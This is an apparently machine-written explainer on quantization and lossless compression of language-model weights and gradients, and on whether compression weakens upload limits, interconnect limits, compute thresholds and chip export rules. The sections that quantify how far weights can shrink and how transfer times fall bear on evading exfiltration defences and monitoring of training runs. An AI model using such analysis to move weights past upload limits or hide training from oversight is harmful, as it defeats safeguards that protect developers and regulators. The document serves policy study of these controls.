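# Does compressing AI model weights and gradients undermine limits on compute and bandwidth?

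## Why AI controls depend on the size of the data

An AI language model is stored as a long list of numbers, and anyone who has the list and enough chips can run the model. The largest published models contain more than a trillion numbers, in files of a terabyte or more. Training a model that large also takes a lot of bandwidth, because the chips keep exchanging lists of numbers as long as the model itself.

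Several controls on AI, some in use and some only proposed, depend on model files and training traffic staying large. If a model's file is too big to copy out of a data centre unnoticed, a cap on outgoing data helps protect it from theft. If training needs very fast links between chips, governments can restrain or detect it by restricting those links. Compression shrinks both the file and the traffic. Engineers routinely use it to save money and time, so the controls have to work despite it. Whether they do depends mostly on their margins. Fourfold compression would defeat a limit with a threefold margin but not one with a thousandfold margin. A government that misjudges this could rely on a limit that no longer works or give up a cheap one that still does.

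### Parameters, gradients and number formats

A model is made up of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them over many steps. In each step, the model predicts tokens (words or parts of words), and software measures how wrong the predictions were. The software uses the errors to compute the gradient, a list of small corrections to the parameters, and applies these corrections before the next step. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters has a gradient with a trillion entries.

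A format that stores each of these numbers in *b* bits can distinguish at most 2^*b* values, which is over four billion at 32 bits, 65,536 at 16, 256 at 8 and 16 at 4. Developers used to train in FP32, a 32-bit floating-point format (floating point is the computer's version of scientific notation). They then moved to the 16-bit FP16 and now keep most or all parameters in BF16, another 16-bit format, according to *Four Over Six* (2025), a paper on 4-bit rounding. Training with 8-bit arithmetic has since become common. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model with most of its arithmetic in 4 bits.

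The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Real weights do not match these values, so the software groups them into small blocks and stores a shared 8-bit scale factor with each block. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12 and the scale is 0.02. Dividing 0.12 by the scale gives 6, which the format can represent exactly. Dividing a neighbouring weight of 0.045 by the scale gives 2.25, which is rounded to 2 and becomes 0.04 when multiplied by the scale again. This rounding is called quantization, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it a model tolerates.

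The scale factors also take up space, so "4-bit" formats use slightly more than 4 bits per parameter. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 has one for every 16 weights and averages 4.5 bits.

### Size and transfer time

Two formulas cover most of what follows:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

transfer time = size ÷ bandwidth

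Engineers quote file sizes in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so the 8 converts one to the other before the division. For example, a 100 Mbps line (100 million bits per second) carries 12.5 million bytes per second.

Take a model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bits its weights occupy 2 TB, and at 4 bits they occupy 500 GB.

| Link | 2 TB (16 bits) | 500 GB (4 bits) |
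|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps line | about 44 hours | about 11 hours |
| 400 Gbps data-centre link | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |

These are best-case times, since real connections lose some capacity to overhead and other traffic. Compressing from 16 bits to 4 makes every transfer four times faster, while switching from the slow line to the fast link makes it 4,000 times faster. Compression has the smaller effect, but shortening a transfer from two days to one night could still determine whether a security team notices it in time.

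Published models fit the size formula well. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has 375 billion parameters, which should take 750 GB at 16 bits each; its final weights take 758 GB. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi K3* with 4-bit weights in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 TB at exactly 4 bits each. According to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the file is 1.56 TB, which is about 4.5 bits per parameter. Scale factors explain roughly half of the excess, and the rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision.

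Moving the file is slow even for an authorized customer. NVIDIA's deployment guide *Kimi-K3* warns that the download can take several hours, and its script allows four. Downloading 1.56 TB in four hours requires a steady rate of about 870 Mbps.

### Why training needs traffic and serving does not

No single chip can hold a large model during training. NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the memory needed to train Llama-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The weights take about 810 GB at 16 bits. Gradients take another 1,620 GB, the optimizer's running records 4,860 GB, and activations (the intermediate outputs each layer passes to the next) about 5,575 GB. The total is close to 13 TB, about sixteen times the size of the weights, so developers have to spread it over many chips.

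They also want to finish sooner, so they train many replicas of the model at once, each on its own share of the data. Each replica computes a different gradient because it processes different text. If each applied only its own gradient, the replicas would become different models. Ordinary training prevents this by combining the gradients from all replicas at the end of every step, as Narayanan describes in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*. Every replica then applies the same combined gradient.

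A trillion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients has 2 TB to exchange per step. By the transfer formula, each exchange would take 44 hours over a 100 Mbps line, and the transfers for a run of 10,000 steps would take about 50 years. One 400 Gbps link would still add 40 seconds to every step, so large clusters spread the exchange over many such links in parallel. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a milder case, in which each step takes 4 seconds of computing and 60 seconds of synchronising over the internet. The chips then do useful work 6.25% of the time.

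Running a finished model for users, known as inference, is different. Each copy of the model receives a user's text and produces tokens in reply without depending on the other copies, so a company can run a thousand copies that exchange no data with each other.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) roughly estimates the gap between training and inference traffic using DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Its gradient is 1.342 TB at 16 bits. If a training step takes ten seconds, a node (a group of chips with fast links inside it) must send and receive a total of about 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second. For inference, the paper assumes a node of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, or about 1.4 million bytes per second in total. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, training needs 100,000 times as much traffic.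 The step time is a guess and could easily be off by a factor of several, but even a tenfold error would leave a ratio of 10,000.

The gap between training and inference is in the traffic between copies of a model. When one copy spans dozens of chips, those chips constantly exchange activations, in inference as much as in training, so any limit has to apply between copies rather than within one. The gap is widest for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. In reinforcement learning, which developers use afterwards to improve reasoning, the model writes many trial answers for each update to its weights, so from the outside this training looks much more like inference. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of passes that only generate text to passes that compute corrections as high as 1,000 to 1.

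### Three ways to split a training run

Developers divide the work of training by data, by layers or within layers, and large runs usually combine all three.

Splitting by data (data parallelism) is the arrangement with replicas described above. It moves a whole gradient, but only once per step. Low-communication training methods reduce this traffic further by synchronising less often or sending less each time.

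Splitting a model by layers (pipeline parallelism) gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. The groups pass activations forward and corrections back. In Kimi K3, each layer passes on 7,168 numbers per token, about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. A training step processes millions of tokens, so the total is large.

Splitting within layers (tensor parallelism) divides individual tables of weights among the chips, so every chip computes part of every layer's result. The chips must combine their parts before the computation can continue. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, counts two such exchanges per layer in the straightforward version. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so one pass through the model requires 186 exchanges. Splitting the same model by layers into four pieces would require three hand-overs per pass.

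Within-layer splitting therefore needs the fastest links. OLCF's *Distributed Training of LLMs on Frontier* (2025), slides from the Oak Ridge supercomputing centre, recommends keeping it inside a single node. According to NVIDIA's Megatron report, bandwidth between nodes is a fifth to a tenth of what NVLink provides inside one, and splitting by layers handles the lower bandwidth better.

Within-layer traffic usually stays inside the node, layer-to-layer traffic crosses to nearby nodes, and gradients travel the furthest. A limit on long or slow links would therefore affect gradients most, and they are also the traffic that compression researchers have worked on hardest. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Developers often place those sub-networks on different chips, which creates more traffic. In designs like DeepSeek-V3,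 where the experts span several nodes, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time if engineers don't optimise it.

### The four controls

- An upload limit caps the data that may leave the servers holding a model's weights, so that even an intruder in full control of those servers would struggle to get the weights out. The assumption, which Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* spells out, is that the weights are very large compared with what the servers must send to users.
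- An interconnect limit caps the data that nodes may send each other at a level Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe as "enough for inference tokens but not training gradients". It rests on the assumption that nobody can shrink training traffic to anything near the level of inference traffic.
- A compute threshold attaches legal duties or a ban to training runs above a set number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and cluster registration shows regulators who owns enough chips to reach it. The assumption about data is that gradient traffic ties a large run to a few big, well-connected sites, because scattered small ones could not exchange gradients fast enough.
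- An export rule on bandwidth caps how quickly the chips that a country sells abroad can exchange data, even where their arithmetic is fast. It rests on the assumption that training traffic is too heavy for slower links, so that a buyer cannot make up for them with software or with more chips.

The four controls are at different stages. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already includes upload limits in its security measures, and the European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold. Interconnect limits exist only as prototypes. Proposed international agreements vary widely in strictness. In the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), they would ban training runs at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the strictest would require licensing or monitoring for groups of as few as 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

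Compute thresholds depend on data size less directly than the other three controls. Sending a gradient in fewer bits does not reduce the arithmetic that produced it, so compression does not bring a run below the threshold. But it may make the run harder to detect by helping developers spread it over many modest sites. In their conference slides, Kryś and colleagues explain that single huge clusters suited regulators because they were detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated in few hands. A run spread over many sites loses much of that advantage.

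### Three effects of compression

Compression makes weights easier to move, which affects upload limits. It reduces the traffic that training needs, which affects interconnect limits, cluster registration and export rules. It also reduces the hardware needed to run a model, which affects who can use weights they have obtained, and any rule that doesn't cover small groups of chips. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 barely fits on one DGX B300, an NVIDIA machine with eight chips, and it needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips. At 16 bits, the same weights would take up 5.6 TB and need several such machines.

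People often call all of these effects "compression", but a given technique may produce only one of them. NVIDIA's 4-bit training recipe does most of the multiplication in 4 bits but keeps the gradients that replicas exchange in 32 bits, so it doesn't reduce the traffic between replicas. Low-communication training often cuts synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500, according to Kryś and colleagues, but it doesn't make the finished weights any smaller. Weights compressed for sending and unpacked to 16 bits on arrival travel faster but need just as many chips to run.

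A compression ratio also depends on the precision of the original weights. Weights stored at 4 bits each are eight times smaller than at 32 bits, but only four times smaller than at 16 bits.

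## How far model weights can be compressed

Software can shrink a 16-bit model file by about a third without changing the model. Compressing it further means changing the weights, and how far that can go depends on how much damage to the model a user will accept and on whether anyone runs the tests that would reveal the damage.

### Lossless compression

BF16 stores each number as a 1-bit sign, an 8-bit exponent (which power of two) and a 7-bit fraction, or mantissa. Eight exponent bits can represent 256 powers of two, far more than trained weights need, because the weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 30% of values have a size between 0.5 and 1, 27% between 1 and 2, and 19% between 0.25 and 0.5, so three exponents cover about three quarters of the values.

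A Huffman code makes use of this by giving common exponents short codes and rare exponents long ones. No such code can have an average length below the entropy,

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

where p is the share of weights that have a given exponent. For a bell curve the exponent's entropy is about 2.5 bits, according to *LCT* (2026), a paper on lossless compression during training. The sign and mantissa bits are nearly random, and no code shortens random bits. Eight of the 16 bits therefore have to stay, the other eight shrink to between two and a half and three, and the total comes to about 10.5.

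Real models behave much like the bell curve. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that recent language models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, with an entropy of about 2.6 bits. Its format, DFloat11, cut Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB and left the model's outputs identical bit for bit. *ZipServ* (2026) gives exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three other models, which implies a best possible compression ratio of about 1.51. The older FP16 format has only five exponent bits, so there is less to save. *Huff-LLM* (2025) cites savings of 17% to 33% from earlier work, with BF16 models at the upper end.

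Lossless methods save less when weights are already stored at low precision. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) extends the idea to 8-bit weights, whose exponents also carry 2 to 3 bits of information. But the most common 8-bit format has only four exponent bits, so the saving is one or two bits out of eight. The paper derives a theoretical limit near 4.67 bits per weight for this approach. Lossless coding would probably shrink a 4-bit file very little.

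### The fewest bits for a given error

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest number of bits that can describe data to within a given error. For independent numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², an ideal code that spends R bits per number leaves a mean squared error of

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

Removing one bit per weight doubles the typical error and quadruples the squared error. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the typical error four times as large, even with the best possible code.

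Errors in a layer's weights matter only through their effect on its output. The layer multiplies its weights by the incoming activations, so an error does more harm where the activations vary a lot. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) derives the compression limit when error is measured at the layer's output. The ideal code assigns most of its bits to the directions in which the activations vary most, and none to those in which they barely vary.

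Suppose the activations have two independent directions with variances of 16 and 1, and the weights have variance 1. Using one bit for each direction leaves squared errors of 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. Using both bits for the first direction leaves a squared error of 1 in each, which cuts the average by more than half with the same number of bits.

WaterSIC approximates this allocation. When rounding is fine, it provably comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit. The remaining gap comes from rounding each weight separately instead of in large groups. At fine precision, better rounding alone can therefore shrink a trillion-parameter model's file by at most another 32 GB without adding error.

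That limit applies only when the weights are treated as independent random numbers and the goal is to reproduce each layer's output. A developer can avoid it by retraining the model until different, simpler weights give equally good answers.

### How much a parameter holds

Another way to look for a minimum compressed size is to measure how much information training puts into the weights. If a model held 3 bits per parameter of information that its users needed, a file with 2 bits per parameter would lose some of it.

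Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies to measure how much knowledge a model stores per parameter. Each fictional person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Software chose almost all of these at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of knowledge the collection contained. They trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million such people and worked out how many bits each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. Models stored 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Models with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, even though each token passed through a small part of the network.

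Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The amount memorised rose with the number of training sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

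*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The range is not robust, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the design of Morris and colleagues but used random labels instead of random text, and got 0.78 bits per parameter.

None of these figures is a strict limit on compressing a useful model. They measure what one training procedure stored, and Morris and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound on capacity. A model full of random strings is also the worst case for compression. Much of a working model's value comes from general patterns that help with many texts, and its users may not notice if it forgets some obscure facts, such as little-known people's birthdays. A useful model might therefore still work when compressed below 2 bits.

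A model can also take more bits to store than it holds in knowledge. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' weights to 8 bits, the models still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut this to 0.7, even though 4 bits was twice the space the original knowledge needed, because the rounding method used the space poorly. They tested only one software package and suggested that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training, an approach developers have since adopted.

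### Where rounding does damage

Rounding with a shared scale works the same way for integers as for the 4-bit format described earlier. A 4-bit integer format can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7. In a block with the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.42, the largest absolute value is 0.42, so the scale is 0.42 ÷ 7 = 0.06.

| Weight | Divided by 0.06 | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
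| 0.31 | 5.17 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| −0.12 | −2.00 | −2 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| −0.42 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.42 | 0 |

At 2 bits, the same procedure can use only the values −1, 0 and 1. The scale becomes 0.42, and the restored weights are 0.42, 0, 0 and −0.42. Two of the four weights round to zero, and another is off by a third of its size.

One unusually large weight can cause similar errors at 4 bits. If the block also contained a weight of 4.2, the scale would be 0.6, and the first four weights would come back as 0.60, 0, 0 and −0.60. Smaller blocks limit the errors to fewer weights but require storing more scales. Some methods multiply the weights by a rotation matrix before rounding, which spreads a large value over many weights. They then undo the rotation when the model runs.

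### Rounding that corrects its own errors

GPTQ, a 2022 method still in wide use, rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the rounding errors. It requires a sample of text to measure which activations tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose a layer computes 0.34 × a + 0.24 × b, and the inputs a and b are nearly always equal. The output then depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, 0.58. If the format allows only multiples of 0.1, plain rounding gives 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5, an error of 0.08. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.28 to 0.3. The sum is now 0.6, an error of only 0.02, even though the second weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding.

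The usual measure of the benefit is perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scores 9.73 before compression. In figures compiled by Lifar and colleagues, plain rounding to 3.125 bits per weight raises that to 16.30, and GPTQ raises it to 12.77. Rounding to an evenly spaced grid with no maximum and then applying a Huffman code lowers GPTQ's perplexity to 10.34. Very large weights then get long codes, but they are so rare that they add little to the average code length.

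GPTQ can in principle fall arbitrarily far short of the theoretical limit, because it uses the same precision for every column of weights. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) calculated the shortfall with activation statistics from Llama-3-8B. When rounding is fine, GPTQ came within 0.1 bit of WaterSIC, another quantization method, after a random rotation. At about 2 bits, WaterSIC gives Qwen3-8B a perplexity of 11.37, compared with 13.97 for GPTQ with a Huffman code (lower is better).

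### Shared codebooks

Weights can also be compressed in groups by using a codebook, which is a list of typical groups. The file contains the codebook and, for each actual group, the number of the closest entry. QuIP# uses a codebook of 65,536 entries, each representing eight weights. An entry number takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight, and the codebook is tiny compared with the model. AQLM learns its entries from the model and restores each group by adding several of them together. In QTIP, the values available for each weight depend on the bits before it, which works like an enormous codebook that doesn't have to be stored.

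Compressing weights in groups works better than compressing them one at a time, because the codebook entries can be placed where real groups are common and because they fill the space more efficiently than a square grid. The gain matters most at low bit widths. Lifar and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with a perplexity of 9.76 before compression. QTIP had a perplexity of 11.17 at 3.02 bits per weight, while AWQ, a simpler method with one scale for each block of 128 weights, had 16.74 at 3.25 bits.

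### Measured losses

The 8-bit results in the table come from the survey in Zhang and colleagues' paper, and those at about 4 bits and below come from Lifar and colleagues' paper. "Tuned" means that after rounding, the researchers retrained only the scale factors so that the rounded model's predictions matched the original's. Higher is better for ratings and accuracy, and lower is better for perplexity.

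| Bits per parameter | Model | Method | Test | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | Llama-3.1-405B | DFloat11 (lossless) | any | same | same |
| 8 | Llama-3.1-405B | FP8 | user rating, coding | 1293 | 1277 |
| 8 | Llama-3.1-405B | FP8 | user rating, long queries | 1282 | 1275 |
| 8 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SmoothQuant | reasoning accuracy | 48.8% | 44.3% |
| 4.125 | Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | perplexity | 9.73 | 10.10 |
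| 4.125 | Qwen3-8B | WaterSIC | perplexity | 9.73 | 9.79 |
| 3.125 | Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | perplexity | 9.73 | 12.77 |
| 3.125 | Qwen3-8B | WaterSIC | perplexity | 9.73 | 10.03 |
| 2.125 | Qwen3-8B | GPTQ | perplexity | 9.73 | 57.51 |
| 2.125 | Qwen3-8B | WaterSIC, tuned | perplexity | 9.73 | 10.18 |
| 2.0 | Llama-3.2-1B | QTIP | perplexity | 9.76 | 18.67 |
| 2.0 | Llama-3.2-1B | WaterSIC, tuned | perplexity | 9.76 | 13.59 |
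| 1.0 | Llama-3.2-1B | WaterSIC, tuned | perplexity | 9.76 | 30.47 |

The choice of compression method matters little at 4 bits per weight, but at 2 bits it determines whether the model works. At 2 bits, GPTQ multiplies Qwen3-8B's perplexity by six, while the best method raises it by 5%. At almost the same bit width, the best method raises the smaller Llama model's perplexity by 39%.

WaterSIC's bit widths are averages, because the codes for different weights vary in length. Standard compression programs reached the predicted sizes, so the figures are reliable for storage and transfer. Lifar and colleagues did not test how fast chips could unpack such files while running a model, and they tried only small and medium-sized models.

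### What short tests miss

Perplexity can hide damage from compression because it averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. It can also improve without the model becoming more capable. With tuning, the 4.125-bit version of Qwen3-8B scores 9.67, slightly better than the original. Rounding adds no information to the model, so the tuning probably fitted it a little more closely to that sort of text.

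Zhang and colleagues point out that 8-bit weights are considered safe on the basis of benchmarks that cover few kinds of task. They collected some cases where harder tests found losses, though some of these are stronger evidence than others. In blind comparisons, users rated the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B 16 points below the original on coding and 7 points below it on long queries. They call the drop notable, but under the usual rating formula it means that users prefer the original in about 52% of coding comparisons and 51% of comparisons on long queries. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 9.51% to 7.25% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but scores that low are a poor basis for measuring a difference.

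The 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss on reasoning tests is more worrying. It averaged 4.5 points across competition mathematics, science and programming. The weights may account for only part of this loss, because the model was very small and the researchers also rounded other values, including its stored record of the conversation so far. But rounding probably does more harm in reasoning than in a multiple-choice test, because a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

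In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. The researchers rounded the weights in each checkpoint to 3 bits and measured how much worse the model performed. The stage that taught the model general reasoning made it much more sensitive to rounding, while the stage that taught it to handle long texts made it less sensitive.

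Kimi K3 is the best evidence that 4-bit weights can support demanding work. On Moonshot AI's own figures, it scores 93.5 on the hardest GPQA questions, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It gets 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 88.0. On a test of reasoning over long documents, it scores 74.7, a point above GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons show that any loss from using 4-bit weights was small enough to leave the model close to the frontier of mid-2026, though they can't show how much better a 16-bit Kimi K3 would have done.

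### Training for low precision

Moonshot used quantization-aware training from the fine-tuning stage onwards, rather than simply rounding a finished model. In this method, the model computes its predictions with rounded weights while the software applies corrections to a more precise copy. Training can then find weights that still work after rounding. Lifar and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers should devote 10–20% of the training data to this phase.

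BitNet, a line of models from 2023 onwards, is trained from the start with weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Five such weights have 3^5 = 243 combinations, which fit in one 8-bit byte, so a practical file needs 1.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a trillion parameters would take 200 GB.

The comparison with a 16-bit model is less flattering than those sizes suggest, because a low-precision parameter does less work. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted this as an effective number of parameters,

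N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where N is the actual number, P the bits per weight during training and γ a constant. At 16 bits the bracket is close to 1. As P falls it shrinks, slowly at first and then fast, and the developer needs more parameters to reach the same quality. The paper concludes that the race to train below 4 bits may be a mistake. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which trains with codebooks at very low widths, uses a similar formula with diminishing returns from each extra bit.

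Researchers disagree about how many bits per parameter give the best model for a fixed file size. Lifar and colleagues note that one study puts the best number below 2 and another slightly above 3. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) suggests why there may be no single answer. In its fits, the minimum number of bits per parameter needed to match full precision depends on the amount of training data, and larger models need fewer.

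### One bit and below

A codebook makes it easy to store weights in less than one bit each, though it is difficult to keep the model useful at that size. If every weight is either −1 or 1, a group of ten has 1,024 possible patterns. With a codebook of the 512 most useful patterns, each group needs only a 9-bit entry number, or 0.9 bits per weight.

*BTC-LLM* (2025) uses this kind of codebook on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and reports better results at 0.9 bits than earlier methods got at 2. This is a weak comparison, since GPTQ at about 2 bits leaves Qwen3-8B close to useless. These LLaMA models also date from early 2023 and had much less training text than current models of the same size, which may have made them easier to compress.

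Some advertised bit widths also leave out part of the file. *BTC-LLM* describes an earlier method, STBLLM, as getting below 1 bit per weight by deleting some of the two-valued weights, but *All for 1-Bit* (2026) lists a version of STBLLM at 3.5 bits. The file also has to record which weights are missing and which scale applies to each group, and this extra information can take more space than the weights themselves. ARB-LLM, another method in the 1-bit literature, takes 2.51 bits per weight.

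Even with those extra bits, some models perform very badly after compression with STBLLM. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 then scores 51% and 50% on two tests with two possible answers per question, about the same as guessing. Compressed to fewer bits with ARB-LLM, the same model averages 61% across seven tests. Qwen3-32B averages 70% with ARB-LLM. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes its own 1-bit method, states that existing ones typically lose a notable amount of accuracy.

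### Do larger or longer-trained models compress better?

Research on training length suggests that the newest models are harder to compress than earlier ones, because developers train them on far more text per parameter. Engineers often say that large models compress more easily than small ones, but this may not hold for the newest models.

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models at various precisions, with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. When they rounded the models with GPTQ after training, the added loss fitted the formula

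added loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. The damage grows exponentially as bits fall. The exponents a and b came out similar, so what matters is roughly the number of tokens per parameter. A heavily trained model has packed more information into each weight, the authors suggest, so disturbing a weight does more harm. Past some point, more training made the rounded model worse.

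The formula also accounts for the engineers' rule, because a larger model trained on the same amount of text has fewer tokens per parameter and so loses less when compressed. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Llama-3.1-405B was trained on roughly the same text, or fewer than 40 tokens per parameter, so its greater tolerance of compression would be expected. If developers increased the text in proportion to the parameters, most of the advantage of size would disappear.

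Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute that longer training is the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, towards the end of training. In earlier studies, longer runs also followed a different learning-rate schedule, so the effects of training length and schedule were hard to separate. SmolLM3 kept its learning rate constant for most of its 11 trillion tokens. Its sensitivity to 4-bit rounding rose early, stayed roughly level, and jumped only when the learning rate came down. In the team's own experiments, models with 160 million parameters had similar rounding errors after 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, once the learning rate had dropped.

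This seems the stronger evidence on large runs, because it includes open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. It does not rule out an effect of training length, however. When the team repeated the earlier experiment with a different schedule, the damage to the smallest models still grew with more data, though more slowly. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), which rounded weights and activations to 4 bits during training, also found that the error rose with the number of tokens and fell with model size.

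Developers can partly control how much compression damages a model. In the controlled experiments, keeping the learning rate higher reduced the damage, and so did averaging the weights of several versions of a model. Heavy training is therefore a weak reason to expect the weights of future models to resist compression.

### What developers release, and what remains possible

Leading open-weight models are now released in compressed form. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its experts in 4 bits and most other parameters in 8. The base version, before fine-tuning, is mainly 8-bit. Experts make up most of the parameters in mixture-of-experts models, so the fine-tuned model's file should be much closer to 800 GB (all 4-bit) than to 1.6 TB (all 8-bit).

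Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model led the open-weight models on the Agent Arena leaderboard, according to 问舟's report for a Chinese technology site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has an "8-bit precision" label, but the weights may be 4-bit, because software often packs two 4-bit weights into one 8-bit unit and the label may describe the unit. Four bits seems more likely because Moonshot built the model on Kimi K3.

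Volunteers use even fewer bits per weight. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a version of Kimi K3, would take about 875 GB at its nominal 2.5 bits per weight. Its developers present it as a showcase for a new rounding method. It is evidence that people will try such low widths on the largest models, but not that the models keep their quality.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the evidence supports roughly these expectations:

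| Bits per parameter | File size | Ratio to 16 bits | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5–11 | about 1.35 TB | 1.5 | no loss, for any BF16 model |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2 | routine; small losses on some hard tasks |
| 4–4.5 | 500–560 GB | 3.6–4 | routine for leading open models, often with training for it |
| 3 | 375 GB | 5.3 | small loss with the best methods, serious loss with simple ones |
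| 2–2.5 | 250–310 GB | 6.4–8 | clear loss of quality; good perplexity results only up to 8 billion parameters |
| 1–1.6 | 125–200 GB | 10–16 | severe loss after rounding, or a model trained for it from the start |
| below 1 | under 125 GB | over 16 | older models of up to 65 billion parameters; widths may omit overhead |

The lower rows are the least certain. The largest model here with test scores below 4 bits has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Larger models may tolerate compression better, as the scaling laws suggest, but nobody has established how much better at a trillion parameters or on long reasoning tasks.

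The ratios also overstate how much further a model already stored at low precision can shrink. A model that its developer stores at 16 bits per weight can be compressed to a quarter of its size with little loss of quality. One already stored at 4 bits can shrink by perhaps a third with a modest loss, or by half with a larger one.

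## Upload limits on model weights

A trillion-parameter model still takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, and a thief needs nearly all of it. Most secrets are far smaller, and a list of passwords or a folder of emails can leave a network in seconds. Because of this difference, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed upload limits in 2024 as a defence against weight theft.

### How much a model writes

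A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount of text customers receive, so the proposal depends on how much text a model generates compared with its own size. Greenblatt expected the two to be fairly close for a developer's best model. The Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget between model size and data, suggest about 20 training tokens per parameter. Greenblatt reasoned that a model's lifetime output would probably be at most 10 to 100 times its training data, because a developer with more demand than that would do better to train a stronger model.

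In Greenblatt's worked example, GPT-6's weights take up 100 TB, and the model writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books total about 10 TB. An intruder who used all the outgoing bandwidth until the last book was finished would have a tenth of the weights.

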